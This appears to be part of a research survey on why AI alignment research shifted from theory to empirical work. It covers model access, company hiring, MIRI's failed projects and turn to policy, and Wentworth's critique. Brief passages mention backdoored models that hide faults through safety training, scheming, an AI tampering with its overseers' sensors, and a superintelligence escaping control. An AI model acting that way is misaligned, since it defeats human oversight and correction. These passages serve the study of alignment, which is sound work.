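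The gap in ability between open and closed models is now fairly small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with published questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. The difference might arise because some developers train on published questions, and it suggests that indexes built on public tests make open models look better than they are. Raschka points out that companies may also have stronger unreleased models.

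Even a ten-month delay would not matter much for most of the experiments above. Cloud and colleagues got clear results from GPT-4.1 nano and a model with 7 billion parameters, both far from the best available. A delay matters more for research on behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems, which company researchers can study first.

### Why access might affect theory

Theory needs no computing power. Anyone who could work on logical uncertainty in 2016 could still do so after GPT-3 appeared, with the same tools and at the same cost. So access to models can explain the increase in experiments, but it doesn't obviously explain why anyone would lose interest in theory.

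Perhaps few researchers switched from theoretical to empirical work, and theory's share fell only because most newcomers ran experiments. Access to usable models would explain this well, since many newcomers had programming and machine learning skills that were of little use to alignment until there were models to work on.

If theorists did leave, access to usable models could have contributed by giving them an alternative. In 2016, people who wanted to work on the alignment of very capable AI had few options besides theory, so some probably chose it because they had nothing better to work on. Once real models were available, spending a year on a theorem meant giving up several experiments that could have been run in that time. Leike's history fits this explanation, since he looked for a complete solution until large language models arrived.

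Models also gave critics something to compare theory with. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post, complains that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". That objection is about relevance, and someone who had never used an API could make it, but it would have been much weaker when no existing model looked like a plausible precursor to advanced AI. The complaint also assumes that many people were still doing theory after such models existed, so access alone had not drawn them away from it.

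Access also helped some theory. Cloud and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Alignment Research Center, proved a theorem that explains an effect they could observe in real models. Agent foundations had less to gain, because no experiment on a language model can confirm or refute a theorem about idealized reasoners. Researchers who left agent foundations must therefore have decided that its theorems were not worth the time or would not be finished soon enough to help.

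## The case that hiring by AI companies did most of it

AI companies could have made alignment research mostly empirical through hiring, even if no theorist changed their mind. A company that sells access to a language model needs people to make the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. As the company grows, it hires more of these people, and they run experiments because they have access to the model and the company wants a better model.

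In Google DeepMind's early 2025 recruitment post, Rohin Shah, who leads its AGI Safety and Alignment Team, explained how working at a company affected his choice of topics. He used to think the team should work on whatever seemed most important, because it could do a better job than most other groups. He had come to prefer research that Google will want to adopt in its own practice at some point, or that needs a leading company's resources, such as large amounts of computing power or the weights of the best models. A theorem about idealized agents would usually meet neither criterion. If someone on the team wanted to do other important work, he was more likely to suggest an outside collaboration.

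Shah let researchers choose their own topics, though, as long as they could convince him that the project might help and could find enough collaborators. He guessed that his views drove about half of the team's priorities, but called the number completely made up. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as similarly saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything. If researchers largely choose their own work, whom a company hires has a large effect on what it studies.

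The job advertisements favour applicants with engineering skills. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years' experience in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, and prefers applicants who have trained large models. Even researchers on the team have to be fairly skilled engineers, according to Google DeepMind's recruitment post of July 2026. Anthropic tells applicants that it views AI research as "an empirical science". In 2025 Shah's team didn't expect applicants to have read hundreds of posts and papers about alignment or to have a plan for solving it. A software engineer could therefore become an alignment researcher without ever having considered theoretical work.

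A July 2026 listing from Google offers $174,000 to $253,000 a year for one of these engineering jobs in San Francisco, plus equity, which a nonprofit can't offer. Companies also compete with each other for researchers. Fortune (2025) describes demand for leading researchers as far greater than supply, and mentions reports that Google DeepMind was using noncompete clauses to keep some of them from joining rivals for six to twelve months. But the same companies also pay people to make models more capable, so high pay explains why someone joins a company better than it explains why they work on safety there.

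### Google DeepMind

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. An earlier DeepMind recruitment post describes the two groups that Shah's team grew out of. The Alignment Team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team tried to make very capable systems do what people want, even when people find it hard to know what they want.

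In August 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in under twenty months. A team member said that any size between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted, which implies an increase of roughly 14 to 24 people. These numbers exclude staff who worked on the safety of current products or on making models resist attacks.

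The team was expensive for its size. Shah wrote in 2025 that he was "pretty unsure" whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on this team, counting salaries and computing power. He had only skimmed a list of Open Philanthropy's grants, and he left out its $30 million grant to OpenAI, which he saw as paying for influence over the company rather than for research. If he was even roughly right, Google's spending on the team was comparable to all of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants.

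The team's work has also moved closer to Google's products. In the discussion of the 2024 summary, a team member estimated that working only on safety methods for current models would slow research about tenfold, and did not want such work to be the team's main activity while models were still fairly weak. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main model, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now has a group called Deep Alignment that works with Gemini's developers to change the model itself. The team's interpretability researchers have helped add probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to Google's defences against misuse. The team expects to put a growing share of its effort into implementation, according to the July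 2026 recruitment post.

Shah and Farquhar explain the change by arguing that today's models are probably similar enough to the systems that will greatly speed up AI research for progress on today's models to carry over. They add that features of current models may persist in later ones, and that if AI develops quickly, Gemini models of the near future could be doing that research themselves. This is a tractability argument much like Leike's. The team's move into product work therefore depended partly on what its members believed, since they had access to Gemini for years before most of them thought that aligning it was a good use of their time. But people whose employer wants a better Gemini have an obvious incentive to find the tractability argument convincing.

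### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's largest public commitment to alignment was its Superalignment team, announced in July 2023 with a promise of 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got close to that much. One of them said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Leike left for Anthropic, criticizing OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

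Superalignment therefore shows that a company can announce resources for alignment without supplying them, and can withdraw what it does supply within a year. As far as the public record shows, no one returned to theory because it ended. In 2025, Arb Research found no named successor at OpenAI but listed several safety teams. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems and Mia Glaese as head of Alignment. Their groups' work includes interpretability, automated alignment research, evaluations and methods to stop models from scheming.

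OpenAI also created a mission alignment team in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later closed it and moved its seven employees to other teams. Despite its name, the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, so its closure is poor evidence about technical research.

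Anthropic's research was empirical from the start. The company tells applicants that it continues many lines of research its team pursued before Anthropic existed, including GPT-3, interpretability and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, working on subjects from interpretability to models' possible welfare.

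The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on each safety team. OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams but gave no numbers, so only outside estimates are available. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates 40 full-time-equivalent staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It bases these figures on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and calls them intuitive guesses. One commenter thought Google DeepMind had more than 40, and another was surprised that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so low. Shah also thought that Anthropic's team was probably much larger than his own, and that OpenAI's had been about the same size as his until people began to leave.

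A much larger count appeared in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a column which said that investment in safety staff looked like "a rounding error" beside what the companies spend on making models more powerful. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, the column counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with roughly 200 of them at OpenAI. OpenAI can't plausibly have gone from 15 alignment researchers to 200 in a few months. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define a safety role, which could include people who moderate content or write policy. Neither estimate can show yearly growth, and only Google DeepMind has published growth rates.

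### People who moved to companies

If companies had hired many researchers away from theory groups, their growth would have reduced the amount of theoretical work as well as its share. The best-known move of this kind is Evan Hubinger's, from MIRI to Anthropic. At MIRI he wrote about how a trained model might come to pursue a goal of its own and behave well only until training ended. He now studies the same problem by experiment at Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Stress-Testing team and has trained models with hidden faults to see whether safety training removes them. His move did not take a specialist away from agent foundations, however, because his work at MIRI was already about machine learning.

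Sam Bowman, by contrast, was an empirical researcher both before and after he joined Anthropic, where he now leads work on alignment evaluations. He previously ran a group at New York University that studied language models. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists that group as having five FTE and closing in 2024. Leike was likewise an empirical researcher before and after his move from OpenAI. Arb Research also names Karnofsky among the people at Anthropic, but he came from grantmaking. Christiano moved in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to theory.

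The recruitment posts suggest that companies mostly hired their alignment staff from among people who already did machine learning. A few prominent careers fit this pattern, but they can't establish how common each kind of move was.

Companies also train people they don't employ. In early 2025 around ten members of Shah's team were doing substantial outside mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised about 50 researchers who produced some 25 papers. By July 2026 many of the people the team had advised were working full-time on safety at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. This mentoring doesn't necessarily favour product work, since Shah preferred to give outside researchers projects that didn't particularly need to be done at Google. But the newcomers were still learning from people who mostly run experiments.

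### Theory inside the companies

Companies employ some theorists too. Google DeepMind has a long-running project on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Researchers hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. In the original theory, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. But the proof assumes perfect debaters, which real AI systems won't be. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it.

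The team's mathematicians have worked on this problem for several years. Their doubly-efficient debate lets an honest debater win with a practical amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. However, the computation needed grows with the length of an argument that a human could judge, and the team wanted it to depend on the length of one that an AI could judge, which may be much shorter. In a later method, prover-estimator debate, the opponent assigns a probability to each claim instead of choosing one to attack. Suppose a liar makes 100 claims, one of them false, and nobody can tell which. The opponent gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. If we treat the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer looks convincing. To defend it, the liar would have to show which probability is too low,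 which the liar's own obfuscation makes impossible.

Another group at Google DeepMind uses causal models to study agents and their incentives. It has proved that any generally competent agent must learn a model of its world. It has also proved that an observer can infer the model's contents from the agent's behaviour without assuming that the agent is highly rational. This work is close to the subject matter of agent foundations.

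So a company's growth can add theoretical jobs as well as empirical ones. Theoretical jobs seem to be a minority even at Google DeepMind, whose safety team believes it relies more on conceptual arguments about future AI than the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI do. Shah and Farquhar write that most of the effort on debate and related methods now goes into experiments, and the causal group is developing tests of how strongly language models pursue goals. The theory also has to be useful to the rest of the programme. In 2024 the team expected to use further progress on the mathematics of debate to choose which versions to test on real models.

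### Whether post-training is alignment research

RLHF is part of post-training, which is all the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff do such work at AI companies "in some sense". OpenAI's alignment team was clearly doing alignment research when it developed InstructGPT, but an engineer who applies the same method to a later model may not be doing research at all. Much post-training also simply makes models more useful to customers.

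People inside the companies differ on which work counts as alignment research. When Shah compared Google's spending with Open Philanthropy's, he left out the teams that improve RLHF. In 2024 a separate group from his at Google DeepMind handled safety training for current Gemini models, and a member of his team thought that most of the work needed to make present products safe had little to do with problems such as misalignment. The division is now less clear, because the Deep Alignment group studies how Gemini's post-training affects its safety.

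The case for company hiring depends heavily on whether post-training staff are counted as alignment researchers. Without them, the 2025 estimates put only about 90 of some 600 technical safety researchers at companies, too few to account for most of the growth in empirical work. Adding the 500 post-training staff that Arb Research counts makes company employees a majority, but many of them may never have thought of their jobs as alignment research.

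## The explanations theorists give: failed programmes and the pull of easier problems

Company hiring can explain the growth in empirical work, but not why MIRI, the largest alignment group in 2016, gave up most of its research. MIRI's leaders say the work was going too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. John Wentworth, a researcher who looks for mathematical theories of how agents understand the world, has a broader explanation. He thinks newcomers and grantmakers drift towards problems where progress is easy to show.

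### MIRI's research push of 2017

From 2013, MIRI focused mainly on agent foundations. MIRI (2017) announced that it would also explore new research directions, and these projects relied much more on programming. MIRI's leaders later described their main research from 2017 to 2020 as engineering-heavy. Agent foundations had therefore stopped being MIRI's top priority about three years before outsiders could use GPT-3.

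Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that one aim of MIRI's new projects was to find an alternative to gradient descent that would be as widely useful but produce systems people could understand and align. It didn't have to match ordinary machine learning for speed or cost. Another aim was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet turned into software. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. MIRI had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician, but Soares now thought that good engineers could speed up the research too. MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019.

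The researchers ran code to understand something, not to improve an existing system. Soares called this "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. Later concepts let an ordinary student think about these questions clearly. Soares valued logical induction because it reduced this kind of confusion, and did not expect machine-learning engineers to use it.

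In the same document, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and used two comparisons to show why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic, which uses a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, makes the error in a calculation visible but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing an idea like that would be safe. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought MIRI's work might turn out like either one, and that it could take years to find out which.

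Soares also thought secrecy would help the researchers think. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. He expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get outside feedback and persuade donors that the work was worth supporting.

The policy makes it harder to measure what happened to theory. Anyone who counted papers between 2018 and 2020 would have missed most of MIRI's research, while the organization was growing to its largest size. The policy also leaves outsiders with little evidence about why the research failed.

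### "Largely failed"

Soares reported the failure in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020). He wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. They lost hope partly because progress was slow. They believed alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that slow progress on the right problem was no better than giving up and trying something else.

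Money was not the obstacle, since Open Philanthropy alone had given MIRI $4.38 million that year. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the project.

The project that failed was the newer attempt to replace gradient descent, and its failure was not a verdict on agent foundations. In the same year Scott Garrabrant, lead author on *Logical Induction*, published a theory called Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary, with information coming in and actions going out. In Garrabrant's theory, the boundary depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner is considering. MIRI called the two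 theories its most interesting public work of the year.

The leaders also remained pessimistic about most of other people's alignment proposals that they had seen, and they expected their next attempt to look different from the work that was popular elsewhere. If optimistic arguments about language models had persuaded them, they would have moved towards experiments on those models.

### From research to policy

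MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan but didn't find one. During that time it gave smaller-scale support to agent foundations and to what was left of the 2017 projects. It changed direction in 2023, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in a strategy update at the start of 2024. MIRI's top priority was now to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Communications would support that goal, and research would probably be a lower priority than both.

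Bourgon gave two reasons for the timing. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Some staff had also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median guess was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

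Better language models therefore contributed to the decline of theory at MIRI by making the deadline look closer, not by giving theorists something new to experiment on. A closer deadline most weakens the case for research that needs decades. Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further and thought people should find ways to make humans more intelligent before attempting any technical alignment.

In a dissent published with the strategy update, one MIRI staff member argued that research was still what MIRI did best, at least beyond the short term. The dissenter wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards. They also thought good technical arguments would do more than public campaigning to persuade government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies.

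In its newsletter that summer, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organization, but they increasingly doubted that such work would produce important results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it become an independent group that MIRI would house but not fund from its general budget. They decided it was better to part ways.

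The researchers lost their salaries when the team closed, but they planned to carry on independently, so the closure did not immediately reduce the number of people who wanted to do agent foundations. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The decision about the team's future, followed by grant applications and a job search, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

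### What happened to MIRI's budget and staff

In its update at the end of 2024, MIRI reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the most in 2020 and the least in 2022. The number of researchers it had each year is harder to establish, but its updates show when the research effort grew and shrank.

| Year | Spending | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | Up by two late in the year, towards a goal of ten new researchers by the end of 2019 |
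| 2019 | Between $5.4 million and $7.7 million | Still working on the 2017 projects and agent foundations |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | MIRI's total staff at its largest; some researchers leaving by December |
| 2021 | Between $5.4 million and $7.7 million | Alignment research scaled back |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Smaller research effort continues |
| 2023 | Between $5.4 million and $7.7 million | Turn to policy and communications begins |
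| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Agent foundations team leaves in June |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million (projected) | A small amount of technical alignment research |
| 2026 | About $8 million (projected) | Hiring planned mainly in communications and governance |

MIRI's spending recovered to about its 2020 level, but its theoretical research did not recover. By late 2025 its communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that year. MIRI's projection for 2026 put $3.2 million into outreach, $2.6 million into operations and $2.3 million into research, which included most of the governance team's work. MIRI's total budget is therefore a poor measure of its work on alignment theory, most of which has ended since 2020.

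MIRI's retreat reduced both the amount of theory that an established organization paid for and theory's share of the field. But the money and the leaders' time went into politics, and the people who made these decisions mostly did not become empirical alignment researchers.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute, another early home for theoretical work, closed on 16 April 2024, about ten weeks before MIRI's agent foundations team left. Nick Bostrom had founded it at the University of Oxford in 2005. In its closing statement, the institute blamed administrative trouble with its host, the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had stopped the institute from raising money or hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

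The institute covered many subjects besides AI, but some of its researchers did theoretical alignment work. Stuart Armstrong, who was also a research associate at MIRI, worked with colleagues at DeepMind on agents that learn their goals while they act. Such an agent may be able to influence what it learns, for instance by steering towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. They worked out the conditions under which the agent can't do this.

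None of the stated causes is about whether theory was succeeding. The institute could not replace people who left after 2020, so it had probably lost much of its research capacity well before it closed.

### Wentworth: how a field can drift towards easier problems

Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) opened with an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thought most alignment researchers were similarly working on problems that were easy to make progress on instead of the ones that would decide whether humanity survives. He wanted to explain how this had come about, and referred readers to earlier essays by himself and Soares instead of trying to prove that it was true.

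He illustrated his main explanation, which does not require anyone to be foolish or dishonest, with two imaginary computer science graduates, Alice and Bob. They enter the field through a short grant or a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Alice chooses the problem of extracting the information a model contains when people can't check its answers, and Bob chooses debate between AI systems. After a few months, Alice understands her problem much better and has correctly realized that she is making no progress towards solving it, so she moves to technical governance. Bob carries on because he has some small results, which make him feel that he is making progress and show his funders that he has produced something.

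It is very hard to measure how much either project helps humanity survive, but it is easy to see who has results. If enough people go through the same process, the field fills up with people like Bob. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 newcomers start out, half on hard problems and half on easier ones, and their grants come up for renewal every six months. Each time, 20% of the people on hard problems have enough results to be renewed, compared with 80% of the others. After one renewal, 10 people remain on hard problems and 40 on easier ones. After two, there are 2 and 32. The share working on hard problems has dropped from 50% to 6% in a year, even though nobody changed their mind about which problems matter.

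Grant length makes a large difference here. If researchers faced only one renewal, after a year, with the same chances of passing it, the share would still be 20%. Wentworth's mechanism should therefore be weaker where researchers have secure, long-term funding, which people could test.

Wentworth also described how a single researcher may turn to easier problems. In his example, Carol works on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the worst case nobody would notice the failure, so nobody could learn from it. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She may then tell herself that the easier version is a useful step, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thought, she doesn't ask whether her work brings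 anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence, because her friends treat it as useful.

AI companies may select ideas in a similar way. Wentworth imagined a chief executive who wants to build general AI first and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser says that alignment is very hard and that racing is incompatible with it. Another holds views that could, at a stretch, be read as permitting a race. The executive adopts the second adviser's views, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favourable to racing. This would help explain why companies hire for some kinds of alignment research and not others, though Wentworth offered it as a story and gave no evidence from inside a company.

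He mostly blamed recruitment. He thought university clubs run by the effective altruism movement had brought in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who lacked the technical knowledge to see a way into the hardest problems. He wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. He had met people like this at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, though he added that theorists were not the only ones who could make progress.

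### What people in the field said in reply

Some of the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* seem to support its argument. One person had spent months at a time on the hard version of the problem, isolated and without funding, and had burned out every time. Another said junior researchers have an incentive to keep producing papers for longer than they should, and that short grants had delayed the commenter's own decision to stop. A doctoral student in physics, the sort of recruit Wentworth wanted, knew of no way into the field except MATS and feared it would lead to the kind of work Wentworth was criticizing. These people chose to respond to an essay that described their own experience, so their comments can't show how common that experience is.

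His claims about recruitment held up less well. A commenter with figures from MATS replied that only about 20% of participants in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, the forum LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. But the selection mechanism operates after people arrive, so it could still affect a much more experienced group. Another defender of MATS partly conceded this, and hoped to find money that would let some participants explore for one or two years without the pressure of a six-month grant.

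Introductory courses may push people towards experiments. One commenter said that BlueDot, which runs some of the best-known courses, had dropped its agent foundations module. Three of the five articles in its short course on why alignment is difficult were about training models with feedback from people or AI.

Researchers who favour experiments objected more to where theorists had been searching. One called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's worst mistake was to wait so long before working with real models. Early theory sometimes assumed an agent with unlimited computing power, or a sharp boundary between the agent and the world, and neural networks turned out to be quite different. A defender of theory answered that mathematicians in every field study the infinite limit, including those who prove theorems about neural networks. *Embedded Agency* shows that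 agent foundations researchers were themselves trying to remove the boundary. This is a good answer to the charge that they made naive assumptions, but it doesn't show that their theorems will ever apply to a real system.

Several people said that theory lacks feedback. A long chain of abstract reasoning can go wrong at any step, and a theorist may not find out for years. One critic pointed out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Christiano once published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. Most of these views must be wrong, so a person who refuses to be distracted by easier problems may spend a career on an irrelevant one. The critic guessed that this had historically been as big a problem as the one Wentworth described, and added that many of the leading research programmes of 2018 had made little progress.

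*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had made a related argument about Christiano's own theoretical work, that progress on alignment will probably come from experiments because nearly all progress in deep learning did, often through crude tricks. Another of Wentworth's readers quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. MIRI's favourite comparison supports putting theory first. Yudkowsky imagined people trying to land on the Moon before anyone had discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Which comparison fits depends on whether people will survive their early failures. Engineers could learn from a steam engine that exploded, but MIRI's leaders expect that nobody would get to learn from a superintelligence that escaped control. If they are right, the record of deep learning is little guide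 to whether experiments will be enough.

One commenter defended searching under the streetlight if the keys might be there, because the drunk would at least have a chance of finding them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are under the light, where he is certain to see them, and an 80% chance that they are in the park, where he has only a 5% chance of finding them in the dark. Searching under the light will then succeed 20% of the time, and searching the park 4% of the time (0.8 × 0.05). A reviewer who returned to Wentworth's essay about a year later likewise thought that much of what he complained about was sensible prioritization. In the joke, though, the man knows his keys are in the park. Wentworth is about that sure that most experiments on current models miss the central problem, while his critics are less sure.

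Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI, doubted that anyone can be so sure in advance. For years specialists in language dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues when it came out. Wentworth replied that his test is whether a piece of work will still matter once people have solved the rest of the problem, and that most research on today's models fails it. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might well be on course to deal with the core problems if the field had ten times as long as it seems to have. He therefore does not object to experiments in general, and a fall in theory's share of the field would not by itself prove him right.

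Even people who share Wentworth's taste for theory were divided. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize ILIAD, wrote a parody in which a physicist dismisses research he hasn't bothered to understand. Gietelink Oldenziel had a point, especially about Carol. Wentworth wrote that anyone avoiding a hard problem will always find an excuse, so no reason a researcher gives for choosing an experiment could count against Wentworth's explanation. The story of Alice and Bob is much easier to test because it predicts who gets funding and who leaves.

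### What each account leaves unexplained

MIRI's history can't explain why so many newcomers chose experiments. Few of them had worked there, and MIRI was telling people that technical research of every kind was unlikely to succeed in time. A person who believed that would have gone into policy. Wentworth's mechanism explains the newcomers' choices. It also explains why theory might not recover after an established group gives it up, since each new theorist has to get through several rounds of funding with little to show.

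But Wentworth's mechanism doesn't explain why MIRI stopped. MIRI had the financial security that Alice lacked. At the end of 2024 it had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it hadn't needed a formal fundraiser since 2019. Its leaders had also freed researchers from having to impress outsiders, or even tell them about the work. They gave up anyway because they could see for themselves that they weren't getting far enough. MIRI resembles Alice in that respect, and also in turning to governance, since it set up a technical governance team afterwards. Longer grants would protect theorists from impatient funders but wouldn't stop them from reaching the same conclusion.

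The pull that Wentworth describes probably grew stronger once capable language models were available, because they gave Bob far more projects to choose from. Funders liked visible results in 2017 too, but there were fewer easy experiments to do then, so incentives alone don't explain the timing.

MIRI's pessimism may have discouraged people who never worked there. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported said that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The researcher thought this was unfair to agent foundations, because MIRI had also neglected relevant work by outsiders and organized itself badly. If so, some newcomers may have avoided theory before they applied for a grant, because the people best known for it had said there wasn't enough time.

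## How to decide whether a project is theoretical or empirical

Some researchers who never worked on agent foundations still spend much of their time on mathematics. Two small groups, Timaeus and Simplex, use advanced mathematics to explain what happens inside neural networks. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists both under interpretability, with eight FTE at Timaeus and two at Simplex. Its agent foundations category has three groups that were still active in 2025 (CORAL, Dovetail Research and Orthogonal), with a total of eight FTE. Counting Timaeus and Simplex as theory would raise that total from 8 to 18 without any change in the work being done.

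Counting the work of Timaeus and Simplex as theory also makes any decline in theoretical work between 2017 and 2025 look smaller. Timaeus was founded in 2023 and Simplex in 2024, so their work raises the 2025 figure without changing the 2017 one.

### Two questions to ask

Most projects can be classified by whether the researchers study an idealized agent or a trained network, and whether their evidence is a proof or an experiment. "Proof" has to include careful argument from definitions, because much of agent foundations is philosophy.

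| | Proof | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized agent | Theorems about logical induction | Computer simulations of simplified agents |
| Trained network | A proven limit on how often a network can fail | Tests of InstructGPT on customers' prompts |

By any definition, theorems about logical induction are theoretical and tests of InstructGPT are empirical. People disagree mostly about how to classify proofs about trained networks and projects that combine a proof with an experiment.

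When a project combines theory and experiments, it helps to ask what would remain without the mathematics. Without their theorem, Cloud and colleagues would still have shown that a model can pass on a trait through lists of numbers, so their study is empirical. Simplex's researchers would have nothing to test without the mathematics, because they use it to work out what pattern a network should contain before they look for it.

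The answers can then feed three counts of theory:

- The narrow count includes only agent foundations, meaning proofs and arguments about idealized agents themselves: how they should reason, form concepts, make decisions or change their own programs.
- The middle count adds worst-case theory, complexity-theoretic work (proofs about what someone with limited computing power can check) and formal guarantees (proofs that a particular system or its output meets a written requirement).
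- The broad count adds mathematical theories of trained networks that researchers test by experiment. A proof that helps to build such a theory counts too, even if it comes without an experiment of its own.

Other experiments on trained networks are in none of the three.

### Natural abstractions and assistance games

Wentworth mainly studies natural abstractions, a subject that covers how a learner comes to divide the world into concepts and when one learner's concepts can be translated into another's. Arb Research describes the eventual hope as finding the part of an AI that works like a goal and replacing it with the user's values, expressed in concepts the AI already has. The proofs are about learners in general, so they belong in the narrow count. A test of whether two language models share a concept would be empirical.

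Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley study cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called the assistance game. A person and a robot have the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person says and does. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the person wanting tea and 40% to coffee. The right drink is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking loses 1 point. Fetching tea without asking earns 6 points on average and asking first earns 9, so the robot should ask.

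A theorem about how such a robot should behave is about an idealized agent, so it belongs in the narrow count, although few people would group it with MIRI's work. Arb Research's list for the subject also includes AssistanceZero, an empirical project by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues that trains networks to play assistance games. Giving all of CHAI's work one label would therefore misclassify some of it.

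### Debate and guaranteed-safe AI

The proofs about debate assume perfect debaters, which are idealized agents. Researchers study these debaters to design a way of supervising AI, not to understand agents, so the middle count is the first to include the proofs, as complexity-theoretic work.

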